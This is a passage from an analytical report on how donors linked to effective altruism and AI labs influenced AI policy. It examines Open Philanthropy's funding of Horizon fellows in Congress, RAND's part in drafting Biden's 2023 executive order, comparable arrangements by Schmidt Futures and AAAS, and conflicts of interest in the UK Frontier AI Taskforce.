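Bordelon's case that Open Philanthropy was a source of industry influence rested on its links with two labs, though a donor that fears AI is an unlikely source of such influence. The oldest link was a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, paid over three years. Open Philanthropy presented the grant as the start of a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI was a non-profit at the time and the money was a gift, so Open Philanthropy received no shares, but it did gain a say in how the lab was run.

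When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived with Dario Amodei, who was both a researcher at OpenAI and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, and Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board, citing a potential conflict of interest. He has since said that he has a financial interest in both companies through his wife.

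Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board. An investor gains if the company grows, and a director has a duty to the company whatever his private views on AI. Either interest could lead someone to prefer rules that Anthropic finds acceptable. Together with Karnofsky's marriage, these ties amount to an apparent conflict of interest over any law that affected Anthropic.

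But the people with ties to the labs were at the top of Open Philanthropy, while the accusation concerned junior staff in Senate offices. To reach a senator by this route, a lab's interest would have to influence the grant-maker, then Horizon's choice or training of fellows, and then the advice a fellow gave. Bordelon documented the links between the labs and the grant-maker well. He had much less evidence for the later steps, apart from the fellow in Blumenthal's office, whose personal tie to OpenAI did not depend on Open Philanthropy.

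### Who would gain from licences

Blumenthal's office mattered because in September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a plan that would require companies to get a licence from an independent body to develop the most sophisticated general-purpose models. Such a licence could give the leading labs the control over entry that Stigler described.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, told Politico that Open Philanthropy wanted licensing because it would protect a few large firms in its network. "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further," she said. The New American, a right-wing magazine, also quoted the remark. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, agreed that limits on who may work on risky AI would favour today's leaders. Mike Levine, a spokesman for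 Open Philanthropy, countered that rules aimed only at the most powerful models would put costs on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but leave start-ups and independent researchers alone because their systems are less dangerous.

Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different competitors. Suppose a licence costs $10 million and applies only to models above a certain size. A lab that spends $1 billion on a model pays an extra 1%. A challenger that builds a model of the same size for $50 million pays an extra 20%. A start-up that builds small models pays nothing. Levine's argument holds for the start-up and Raji's for the challenger. How much the licence protects the leading labs depends on where Congress sets the threshold, whether the cost rises with the size of the company, and whether the licensing body can refuse applicants for reasons other than safety.

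The idea of a licensing agency probably did not come from the fellow, because OpenAI's Sam Altman had already asked for one in May 2023, in public testimony before a subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. If OpenAI influenced the plan, its chief executive had a more direct route than a former employee on a fellowship. The fellow might still have affected the details of the plan, which Congress never passed. Bruce Yandle advised people to look for the bootlegger in the details, but nobody has identified a clause that the fellow wrote.

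### The charge of bias and Horizon's defence

Venkatasubramanian's larger complaint was that there was a push to make long-term risk the only thing Washington cared about. He asked what the claims of catastrophe were based on, how likely they were, and how certain anyone could be. Senators should ask fellows the same questions, regardless of who pays the fellows' salaries.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to place people in Congress who might write the laws for that industry. His objection would apply even if every fellow gave honest advice. But it assumes that Open Philanthropy's money is the AI industry's money. That is fair to say of Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, but not of his wider fortune, which came from Facebook. A donor who mainly wants to slow the labs down also has an interest in the law,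 but a different one from the industry's.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions, that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence particular policies. He added that former employees of AI companies are sometimes quite critical of their former employers. Levine denied that Open Philanthropy had any say in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

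These replies answer the charge that the fellows were given instructions, but they are weaker on how the fellows were selected. A programme that chooses people who already worry about catastrophe doesn't need to tell them what to think. Horizon has also said that it does not screen applicants for ideological alignment, but Politico found that wording from 2022 about the interests the programme wanted in its applicants had been deleted. The deletion might mean that Horizon had changed its policy or only its description of the policy, and outsiders can't tell which from the wording alone.

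Applicants also select themselves. An effective altruism website advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under the heading "Global catastrophic risks", so people who care about those risks are more likely than others to hear of it. But the pool is wider than that. Rutgers University has also advertised the fellowship, and a person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism or of export controls. Some have published essays against effective altruism's more apocalyptic arguments and against heavy regulation of AI. No one has published a count of the views fellows held before they applied, which would show how far the programme leans.

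### What the report proves

Bordelon showed that a donor with strong views on AI and links to two labs had paid for people working in many of the offices that would write AI law. This proves both a tie and access. The access is valuable because a staff member who reads drafts and briefs a senator can do things that a lobbyist has to ask for.

He did not show that a fellow changed a bill. Showing that would take evidence such as a senator's position before and after the fellow arrived, successive drafts of a bill, or a memo whose advice the office followed even though it had previously held a different view. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would require even more evidence.

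The lack of such evidence is only weak support for Horizon. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets Americans request documents from federal agencies, so outsiders rarely learn who drafted a clause. A fellow can also affect an office without changing anyone's mind. If a senator is mildly interested in both AI and rural broadband, and an AI specialist arrives free of charge, the office will probably do more on AI. The senator can truthfully say the fellow only helped with existing priorities, even though the donor has affected how the office spends its time.

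A more recent case has the same limits. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and the Washington Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. His office did not reply. During the fellow's time there, Banks's staff had also drafted letters with Elizabeth Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia and China. Ordinary concern about China explains this agreement between a conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat at least as well as the fellow's influence does.

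### Which rules allow it

Politico reported that the fellowships were legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, and Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner repeated that the Act lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress as well as in the executive branch. For Congress this is very probably wrong. In a letter to the White House science office, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2023) describes the Act's programme as one that lets federal agencies take on temporary staff who remain on an outside payroll. The Act's definition of an agency includes some bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, and allows for similar ones, but it doesn't mention the offices of senators and representatives or their committees.

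The Act could therefore cover a fellow at the Defense Department. According to Grassley's letter, official guidance requires a detailed agreement for such a placement, covering its goals, the benefits to each organisation, who supervises and pays the person, and how the federal conflict-of-interest laws apply. A fellow in Heinrich's office would instead come under the Senate's own rules.

Senate Rule 41 permits outside pay but requires disclosure. When someone works for a Senate office for more than four weeks while another organisation pays them, their supervisor must report the source and amount of the pay to the Ethics Committee at the start, every quarter and at the end. Anyone who works full time for more than 90 days in a year must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. That code forbids staff to advance legislation mainly to benefit their own finances, those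 of their family, or those of a narrow group to which they belong. The ban concerns financial benefit, so a fellow who pushes a bill because he shares his funder's fear of AGI doesn't break it.

The House Ethics Manual also allows fellows to keep their outside pay, and it addresses the sponsor more directly. Under the manual, an office should not give a fellow duties that would benefit the sponsoring organisation, directly or indirectly, beyond what the fellow learns. This standard is much easier to apply to a drug company whose employee is asked to work on drug prices than to a charity. If a fellow helps write a rule on dangerous AI models, the charity makes no money, but its funder gets something it wants. Stretton would probably call that a benefit. Horizon could answer that this reading would prevent any cancer charity from sponsoring a fellow who works on health.

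### Eric Schmidt and the White House science office

Politico had already reported on a similar arrangement in the executive branch in March 2022. The philanthropic venture of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had indirectly paid two people at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Business Insider's summary of the report, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt's charity paid salaries of 2 Biden science advisors* (2022). More than a dozen of the office's staff had been associates of Schmidt's, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden’s Science and Technology Office*.

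Schmidt Futures was legally a company and reportedly could not fund posts under the 1970 Act. It instead gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit, which paid the fellows through a programme called the Day One Project. Schmidt Futures was one of the programme's more than twenty backers, but Grassley's letter cites reporting that White House officials sometimes treated Schmidt Futures and the Federation as interchangeable. One official wrote in a 2021 email that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. Aidinoff spent six weeks as a fellow and then became the science office's acting chief of staff. By the end of 2022, Politico had counted more than two dozen officials across the administration whose salaries Schmidt had helped to fund.

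The evidence of a conflict is stronger here than in the Horizon case. Schmidt had personal stakes in AI companies, including Rebellion Defense, which sold AI to the military. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, adds that the science office's lawyers urged one staff member to withdraw from a Schmidt-funded fellowship. The office's former general counsel also described serious ethical concerns. No critic of Horizon has cited a comparable objection from inside a host office.

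Schmidt's views also differed from Open Philanthropy's. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body that called for far more spending on AI research to compete with China. After it closed, he funded a successor that, as Winters notes, dismissed protective regulation of AI as "virtue signaling". Grassley's objection that a sound public purpose "does not include serving the interests of corporations or their shareholders" applies whether a donor's staff call for caution or for speed.

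Schmidt's clearest effect on policy came from his official appointment to the commission, and the two staff salaries probably added little to it. The commission claimed that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills", some of which had already become law. Schmidt held that post openly, after filing 38 pages of financial disclosures that the government withheld from the public.

### AI companies and the AAAS fellows

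In the third case, the companies themselves provided some of the money. In October 2023, the month of Bordelon's report on Horizon, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society that has long placed experts in government, sent six AI specialists to Senate offices, including Schumer's. Politico reported in December that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped to pay for them. The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, which relays Politico's report, puts the five companies' share of the programme's funding at about 35%, with the rest coming from foundations, non-profits and individuals. The society usually relied on the federal government or scientific foundations to fund its technology programmes, and neither Google nor OpenAI had funded one before.

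The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI. He proposed it to the society's chief executive over dinner in July. Mundie told Politico that it was "entirely a personal initiative" and that he had never discussed it with any company he worked for. He said he had informed friends, who decided for themselves whether to contribute. The society said the companies could not influence whom it hired or where the fellows went. Congressional officials cited a shortage of money and staff, and said they would put workers and consumers first.

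Stretton made the same complaint about the AAAS fellows as he had about Horizon, but here he did not need to treat a donor as part of the industry, because companies that the resulting laws would regulate paid part of the fellows' salaries. However, each company paid only a fraction of the cost, alongside its rivals, and the money went through AAAS, an established society. Horizon was a new organisation with one dominant funder, so a donor could have influenced the choice of fellows more easily there, though a donor who wanted to profit from the result had more reason to try at AAAS. Politico did not show that either had happened.

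Money also passes between the programmes. According to grant data in Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, Horizon has given $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. Someone who wanted a Senate fellow free of Open Philanthropy's money would have to check where the fellowship's funding came from, as well as its name.

### Horizon in 2026

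The Horizon Institute for Public Service kept growing despite the controversy. In a job advertisement in early 2026, it reported that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was preparing another 35, its largest group so far. According to the Washington Examiner, nine of its congressional fellows had gone to Republican offices and six to Democratic ones, and others to the White House, the Commerce Department and the conservative Heritage Foundation. This spread suggests that offices of both parties find the fellows useful, but it also gives the programme contacts whichever party is in power.

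Outside funders continue to pay for placements in Congress much as before. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives a 30 August application deadline for 2027 posts, again in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. TechCongress placed fifteen more technologists in congressional posts in 2026, according to its list *Where They're Serving*. Their subjects include AI and export controls.

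Horizon now describes its donors as numerous and ideologically varied, but the public cannot easily check this. In the tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, the two largest gifts for 2024 are $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both organisations manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which people give to charity without their names appearing on the grant, so the money may have come from new supporters or old ones. The Senate's disclosure rule doesn't identify these donors either, because it covers only who pays the fellow, which is Horizon.

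## RAND, its funders and the 2023 executive order on AI

Open Philanthropy also funded the think tanks that Congress and the White House consult about AI. The best known is RAND, a non-profit that grew out of a 1946 research project for the US Army Air Forces and became prominent through its work on nuclear deterrence. It runs four federally funded research centres on national and homeland security. According to RAND's *How We're Funded*, about $243 million of its $470 million revenue for fiscal 2025 came from the military, the Department of Homeland Security and other security agencies. RAND's *Leadership* lists a former defence secretary and a former homeland security secretary among its trustees.

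Officials who cite RAND rely on its reputation for independence, so doubts about its funding extend to them too. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, told a Senate subcommittee that AI could soon help a lone attacker cause a pandemic. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

### The gifts and Jason Matheny

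Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 under its programme on risks from advanced AI. It gave another $10 million for biosecurity in May, according to Brendan Bordelon's October report for Politico, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy lists what appears to be the same gift as $14 million. It gave a further $10.5 million in October, the month of President Biden's executive order on AI, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Its gifts to RAND that year therefore totalled at least $26 million.

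All three gifts were for RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. He put the April money into a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research that policymakers might need. Open Philanthropy said it was impressed by his earlier work, some of which it had funded. Matheny was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy launched with $55 million. He then led White House policy on technology and national security before joining RAND in July 2022, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023).

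In September 2023 Matheny also became one of the first five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, a frontier AI lab. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust can elect and remove some of the company's directors, and would choose a majority of them within four years. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so that they can weigh the public's interest against the shareholders'. Matheny therefore would not have profited from a rule that helped the company. But he had a duty to see that Anthropic pursued its mission while he ran an institution that advised the government on how to regulate the company, which was at least an apparent conflict of interest. Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, another think tank with Open Philanthropy grants, later joined the trust as well.

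### Alstott's licensing proposal

Alstott had worked with Matheny at the White House before both moved to RAND. On 19 April 2023 he emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties". He also said it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. A RAND spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed to Politico that Alstott had sent the email and said he wanted the plan kept private because it wasn't final.

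Think-tank researchers often show drafts to congressional staff, and this one carried a disclaimer that RAND had not endorsed it. But an aide would probably take a licensing plan more seriously because a senior RAND scientist had written it. The request for secrecy also kept opponents of licensing from responding to a proposal that dozens of congressional staff had already read.

The timing is weak evidence that the April gift produced the plan. Alstott had finished a detailed draft and circulated it in Congress by 19 April, so he had probably begun before the money came. The plan also does not seem to be a favour to Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark wrote that June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". However, OpenAI's chief executive wanted licences, as did several people whom Open Philanthropy funded.

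### What RAND proposed and what Biden signed

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The dispute over RAND's role concerns Section 4, which used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence, to make companies report to the government on their most powerful models. The reports had to cover training runs, safety test results, and how the companies protected the model weights, the numbers that determine a model's output.

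In mid-December Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had played a key part in the order. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised the story in a letter to Matheny in September 2024. According to Cruz, Matheny had said a few days before the signing that RAND had helped draft the order. A RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. But Politico reported that RAND staff, including its senior information scientist, had supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4.

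Cruz also claimed that the order captured all six recommendations in Alstott's testimony, which can be checked. The table compares the order's main reporting duties (Federal Register, 2023) with the proposals in Matheny's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and Alstott's *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023).

| | Matheny, June 2023 | Alstott, September 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 |
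|---|---|---|---|
| Large models | Report training runs above 10²⁶ operations | Require security measures above 10²⁶ operations | Report models above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences |
| Computing clusters | Report those with more than 1,000 AI chips | Report those with more than 10,000 advanced chips | Report those able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second |
| Safety tests | Assess risks before training, test before release | Independent assessment, with unsafe models held back | Companies report the results of tests |
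| Cloud customers | Screen all customers before large training runs, through federal contracts | Screen anyone running a very large computation | Propose rules for reporting foreign customers who train large models |

The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the best public evidence of RAND's influence. Matheny gave Congress that figure four months before the order, and Alstott repeated it in September, describing it as several times more than any AI system had used. Both men had recently worked at the White House and may have heard the number from former colleagues there. But together with the reported drafts, the match makes it likely that RAND affected the text.

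In other areas, the order required less than RAND had asked for. Alstott wanted independent assessors and a way to hold back unsafe models, while the order's reporting rules only required companies to disclose their test results. His screening rule covered all customers, while the order's covered only foreign ones. The order's threshold for clusters, 10²⁰ operations a second, was also much looser. If an advanced chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, that threshold corresponds to roughly 100,000 chips, ten times Alstott's figure and a hundred times Matheny's. Cruz's claim is therefore true of the subjects the order covered, but not of the obligations it imposed.

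Cruz argued that the order protected powerful, established AI companies. Matheny had lent this argument some support when he told the House that oversight was "good for business", since safety would win customers' trust. But a duty to report models larger than any then in existence would apply first to the leading labs, and it did not stop a newcomer from building one. The duty was therefore a poor barrier to entry by George Stigler's standards. It could still have led to a stricter regime later, as Alstott's April plan proposed.

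Parts of Cruz's letter are unreliable. He calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", although Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supplied most of its money. He also describes Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's trust, which Matheny had left nine months earlier. Much of the letter concerns a different accusation, that RAND helped the Biden administration censor social media.

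Sella Nevo, who runs a RAND centre on biological and technological threats, defended his colleagues in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. He had co-written a RAND report on protecting model weights, and he said that neither he nor his centre had known about the order. He added that the provisions on weights had already appeared in voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House months earlier. If so, this part of Section 4 did not originate in his report. But Matheny and Alstott also co-wrote the report, and Nevo's account doesn't cover their roles. He also objected to Politico's conspiratorial tone, saying that advising policymakers is "literally what we do". The reply is fair, though an organisation that advises the government should expect questions about who funds it.

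### The House Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, just before Politico's story appeared, leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The executive order had given NIST much of the work on AI safety, and its new AI Safety Institute planned to fund outside research. The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, signed the letter with four subcommittee leaders from both parties. They requested a briefing on the institute's use of funds and asked NIST to make its awards transparently and on scientific merit.

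The committee leaders' main complaint was about the quality of the field. They wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not been improved by answering expert critics, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. These extracts, in the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), do not mention RAND or any donor. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) presented the letter as a request for information about funding and oversight. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) did tie the letter to RAND.

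The complaint applies to RAND, whether or not the signatories had RAND in mind, because researchers who share a donor are not fully independent of one another. Lucas and Lofgren proposed holding AI safety research to the ordinary rules for federal research. Those rules would expose weak studies by donor-funded institutes without excluding good ones.

### Who chooses the questions

Hiday told Politico that RAND had strict rules against funders influencing its analysis, and that the $15 million it had received by then had no bearing on its recommendations. He said RAND had also reviewed Matheny's seat on the trust for conflicts, and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". Matheny gave up the seat in December 2023 to pre-empt potential conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a notice quoted in the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.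 VentureBeat reported that his term was due to end on December 31 anyway. Biden had already signed the order, so the departure removed the tie only for later work.

RAND's rules protect its findings, but funders can still influence which questions it studies. RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that its research topics and questions are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". Suppose a donor pays for ten honest studies of AI and bioweapons, and nobody pays for a study of AI errors in welfare decisions. Even if five of the ten found that the danger was small, a Senate aide looking for RAND's work on AI would find ten studies of one problem and none of the other, and might conclude that the first mattered more.

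Because Matheny decided how to spend the gifts, Open Philanthropy's influence was less direct. It could not order a particular study, but it had chosen to fund someone whose priorities it knew and liked. RAND uses philanthropic funds partly for subjects too new or urgent to attract its usual clients, and in 2023 advanced AI was such a subject. A few million dollars of this money can therefore start a research programme that a much larger defence contract, tied to another question, cannot.

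Government clients also shape RAND's agenda. RAND gets half its revenue from security agencies, so it is likely to study AI as a source of weapons and a matter of competition with China, whoever its donors are. Philanthropic money might even widen the range of questions it studies. Hiday argued that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time, but this holds only if the gifts added to RAND's other AI research rather than displacing it. A list of RAND's AI projects before and after April 2023, with the funder of each, would help show which happened, but neither Bordelon nor Cruz offered one.

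Alstott's testimony does not mention Open Philanthropy, although RAND had received an AI gift from it five months earlier. According to a footnote to the testimony, RAND discloses who funds its published research, but testimony is not a research publication. Adding a sentence there to disclose the gift would have let Romney and his colleagues judge the tie for themselves.

### RAND's funding and the objection since 2024

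Open Philanthropy continued to fund RAND after the controversy. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* records a $2.5 million grant in 2024, and it later gave $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million in May 2025, some of it for a new centre on China.

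A larger grant may matter more to officials. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, a copy of grant records, lists $10 million over three years from September 2025 for Canary, a RAND project that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Officials who cite Canary's results can expect the old objection about funding. They can answer it better if RAND publishes enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

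RAND now lists among its donors Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI risk. It identifies Coefficient as the source of a gift made through National Philanthropic Trust, a detail missing from Horizon's tax filings. RAND does not disclose how much each donor gave, only that the total was at least $100,000. The list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and private-sector clients together supplied less than 1% of RAND's revenue. If the labs influence RAND through money, they do so almost entirely through donors with ties to them.

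Critics on the left have objected to the same network for other reasons. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused EA-linked think tanks of using their access to the Biden White House to promote a hawkish policy on China. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used documents it had obtained to show that Matheny, while in government, had brought Ben Buchanan from CSET into the White House. Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China there, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such limits.

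The documents weaken the comparison with donor-paid fellows. Georgetown University continued to pay Buchanan, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost of his White House work. Anthropic's support for the controls in 2025 doesn't show that it asked for them years earlier. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

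President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In June 2026 he issued his own order, which gives agencies some similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It expands voluntary national security oversight of the most advanced models but doesn't require licensing. The administration's own AI adviser, David Sacks, had denounced EA-linked groups, so it had little reason to do their donors a favour. Trump's order suggests that officials can want early warning about powerful models without any help from Open Philanthropy, but it doesn't show how much RAND's drafts shaped Biden's order.

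## The UK Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute

In September 2023 the British government announced that Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist who had circulated a licensing plan in Congress, would help a new unit in London set up to test the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The unit began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce that month and the AI Safety Institute in November, and has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025. Taxpayers funded it from the start, with an initial £100 million, so critics mainly questioned where its chair, advisers and researchers had come from, rather than the influence of donors on its budget.

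### From white paper to safety summit

The government's March 2023 white paper on AI dealt with existential risk in four words, "high impact, low probability". The Taskforce, which ministers announced that spring, was originally meant to build up Britain's own AI capabilities and encourage the use of safe models, but the emphasis then changed. According to a timeline in the House of Lords committee report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), on 7 June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety, and on 18 June the government named the Taskforce's chair. In July the government disbanded the AI Council, its group of expert advisers since 2019.

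The heads of three labs helped bring about this change. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," he said. All three had an interest in persuading a prime minister that their products were powerful. Sunak began to speak of existential risk, but he also funded a team that could check the labs' claims.

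The official reason for the Frontier AI Taskforce was independent checking. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a "neutral third party" had to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". The labs had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023).

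Ian Hogarth, the new chair, found almost nobody in government who could do the testing. His department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of combined experience. The recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three research groups concerned with AI risk: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research.

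### What Politico and The Citizens reported

A week after the progress report, Politico published an article on the "Silicon Valley doomers" who were shaping Sunak's AI plans. It attributed the change of policy to advisers who sympathised with effective altruism and to Sunak's contact with the labs. Its strongest evidence was about the funding of the Taskforce's partner organisations.

| Partner | Work for the Taskforce | EA-linked money reported by Politico |
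|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals (now METR) | Assess risks from models just beyond the current ones | Its parent body had received $3.25 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation |
| Center for AI Safety | Involve the wider scientific community | $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Develop tests of AI's effects on society | A start-up grant that came from FTX |
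| Trail of Bits | Study AI and cybersecurity | None |

Jaan Tallinn set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the FTX Foundation was Sam Bankman-Fried's charity. After FTX collapsed, ARC Evals' parent organization had promised to return the foundation's money.

Politico also described how one policy proposal reached Downing Street. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank which got most of its money from Tallinn's fund, had worked with academics and staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft on a paper about regulating frontier models, including possible licences for the most powerful ones. The think tank presented the paper to Sunak's AI advisers and senior civil servants, and its head of AI policy was arranging to spend a day a week in the department. These contacts are better evidence of access than a list of grants. The government adopted the word "frontier" but not the licences.

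Some of the unease came from people who worked on existential risk themselves. Luke Kemp, a researcher at a Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded, objected to placing staff from such centres in government while they had deep ties to the labs. Under those conditions, he said, "we can't be trusted as objective and fair regulators or scholars." His colleague Haydn Belfield, an effective altruist, doubted that lobbying explained the change. He said existential-risk groups had petitioned the government for years, and he wasn't sure they had got any better at it.

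Two days before the summit, The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, published a second investigation, *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), in Byline Times. In its briefing, The Citizens called the Taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest". It examined Krueger and three of the seven initial members of the advisory board: Matt Clifford, an investor; Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist; and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher whose later appointment in Washington also caused a dispute. It made no allegation against the other four, a family doctor and three national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

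### Grants, shares and acquaintances

The ties that The Citizens listed differ greatly in strength. Google had given about $10 million since 2016 to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded in Montreal. That is a documented interest, since Mila could lose money if Bengio offended Google. But he had publicly signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, which would have delayed Google's own research, so he is unlikely to have been speaking for the company.

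The briefing then linked Bengio to government contractors through a much longer chain. Bengio had co-founded Element AI, which the software firm ServiceNow bought in 2020. ServiceNow sells to the British government, and one of its partners had a £9 million contract to run the Crown Prosecution Service's IT. The Citizens gave no evidence that anyone who chose Bengio had considered these links, so asking whether they had "any role to play" was guilt by association.

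The Citizens counted five grants to Krueger, worth $2.34 million in total, all from donors linked to effective altruism. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" the money, but Politico described the largest grant, $1 million from Open Philanthropy, as support for his research on preventing human extinction by AI. Unlike shares, a research grant does not grow in value when a lab prospers, but it can give a scientist a reason to keep a donor's good opinion. Krueger called himself "EA-adjacent". The grants are fair evidence that he and the donors shared a view of the danger, but not that he got it from them.

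A government spokesperson told Politico that effective altruism did not have the influence claimed and that the AI strategy also covered the technology's benefits. The progress report said all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. When The Citizens asked what that meant in practice, the department did not reply. It could have ended some of the speculation by publishing each adviser's interests and the decisions they would stay out of.

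### Ian Hogarth's investments

Hogarth had the clearest financial conflict because he was an early backer of Anthropic, whose models the Taskforce was going to test. He had also written a widely read Financial Times article in April 2023, warning that a race to "God-like AI" could destroy the human race and urging the companies to slow down. Effective altruists were pleased by his appointment. A post on their forum, *UK foundation model task force expression of interest*, passed on his appeal for recruits and said he "seems to take X-risks [existential risks] from AI seriously". Its writer had no connection with the Taskforce, but such posts made people who shared the concern more likely to apply.

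The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists the arrangements in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a public register last updated in February 2025. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic and in two smaller companies within the Taskforce's scope, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI firm outside its scope, and arranged to make no personal gain from his holding in Stability AI. He agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share confidential information with outside businesses.

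The department also fixed the sale price of his shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, even if he sold them later, so he could not profit from anything he did or said in office that raised their value. In September 2023 he told a Lords hearing that, if he had to choose, he would call AI "underhyped", according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). This would have sounded like advertising from someone who could still gain from a rise in Anthropic's share price.

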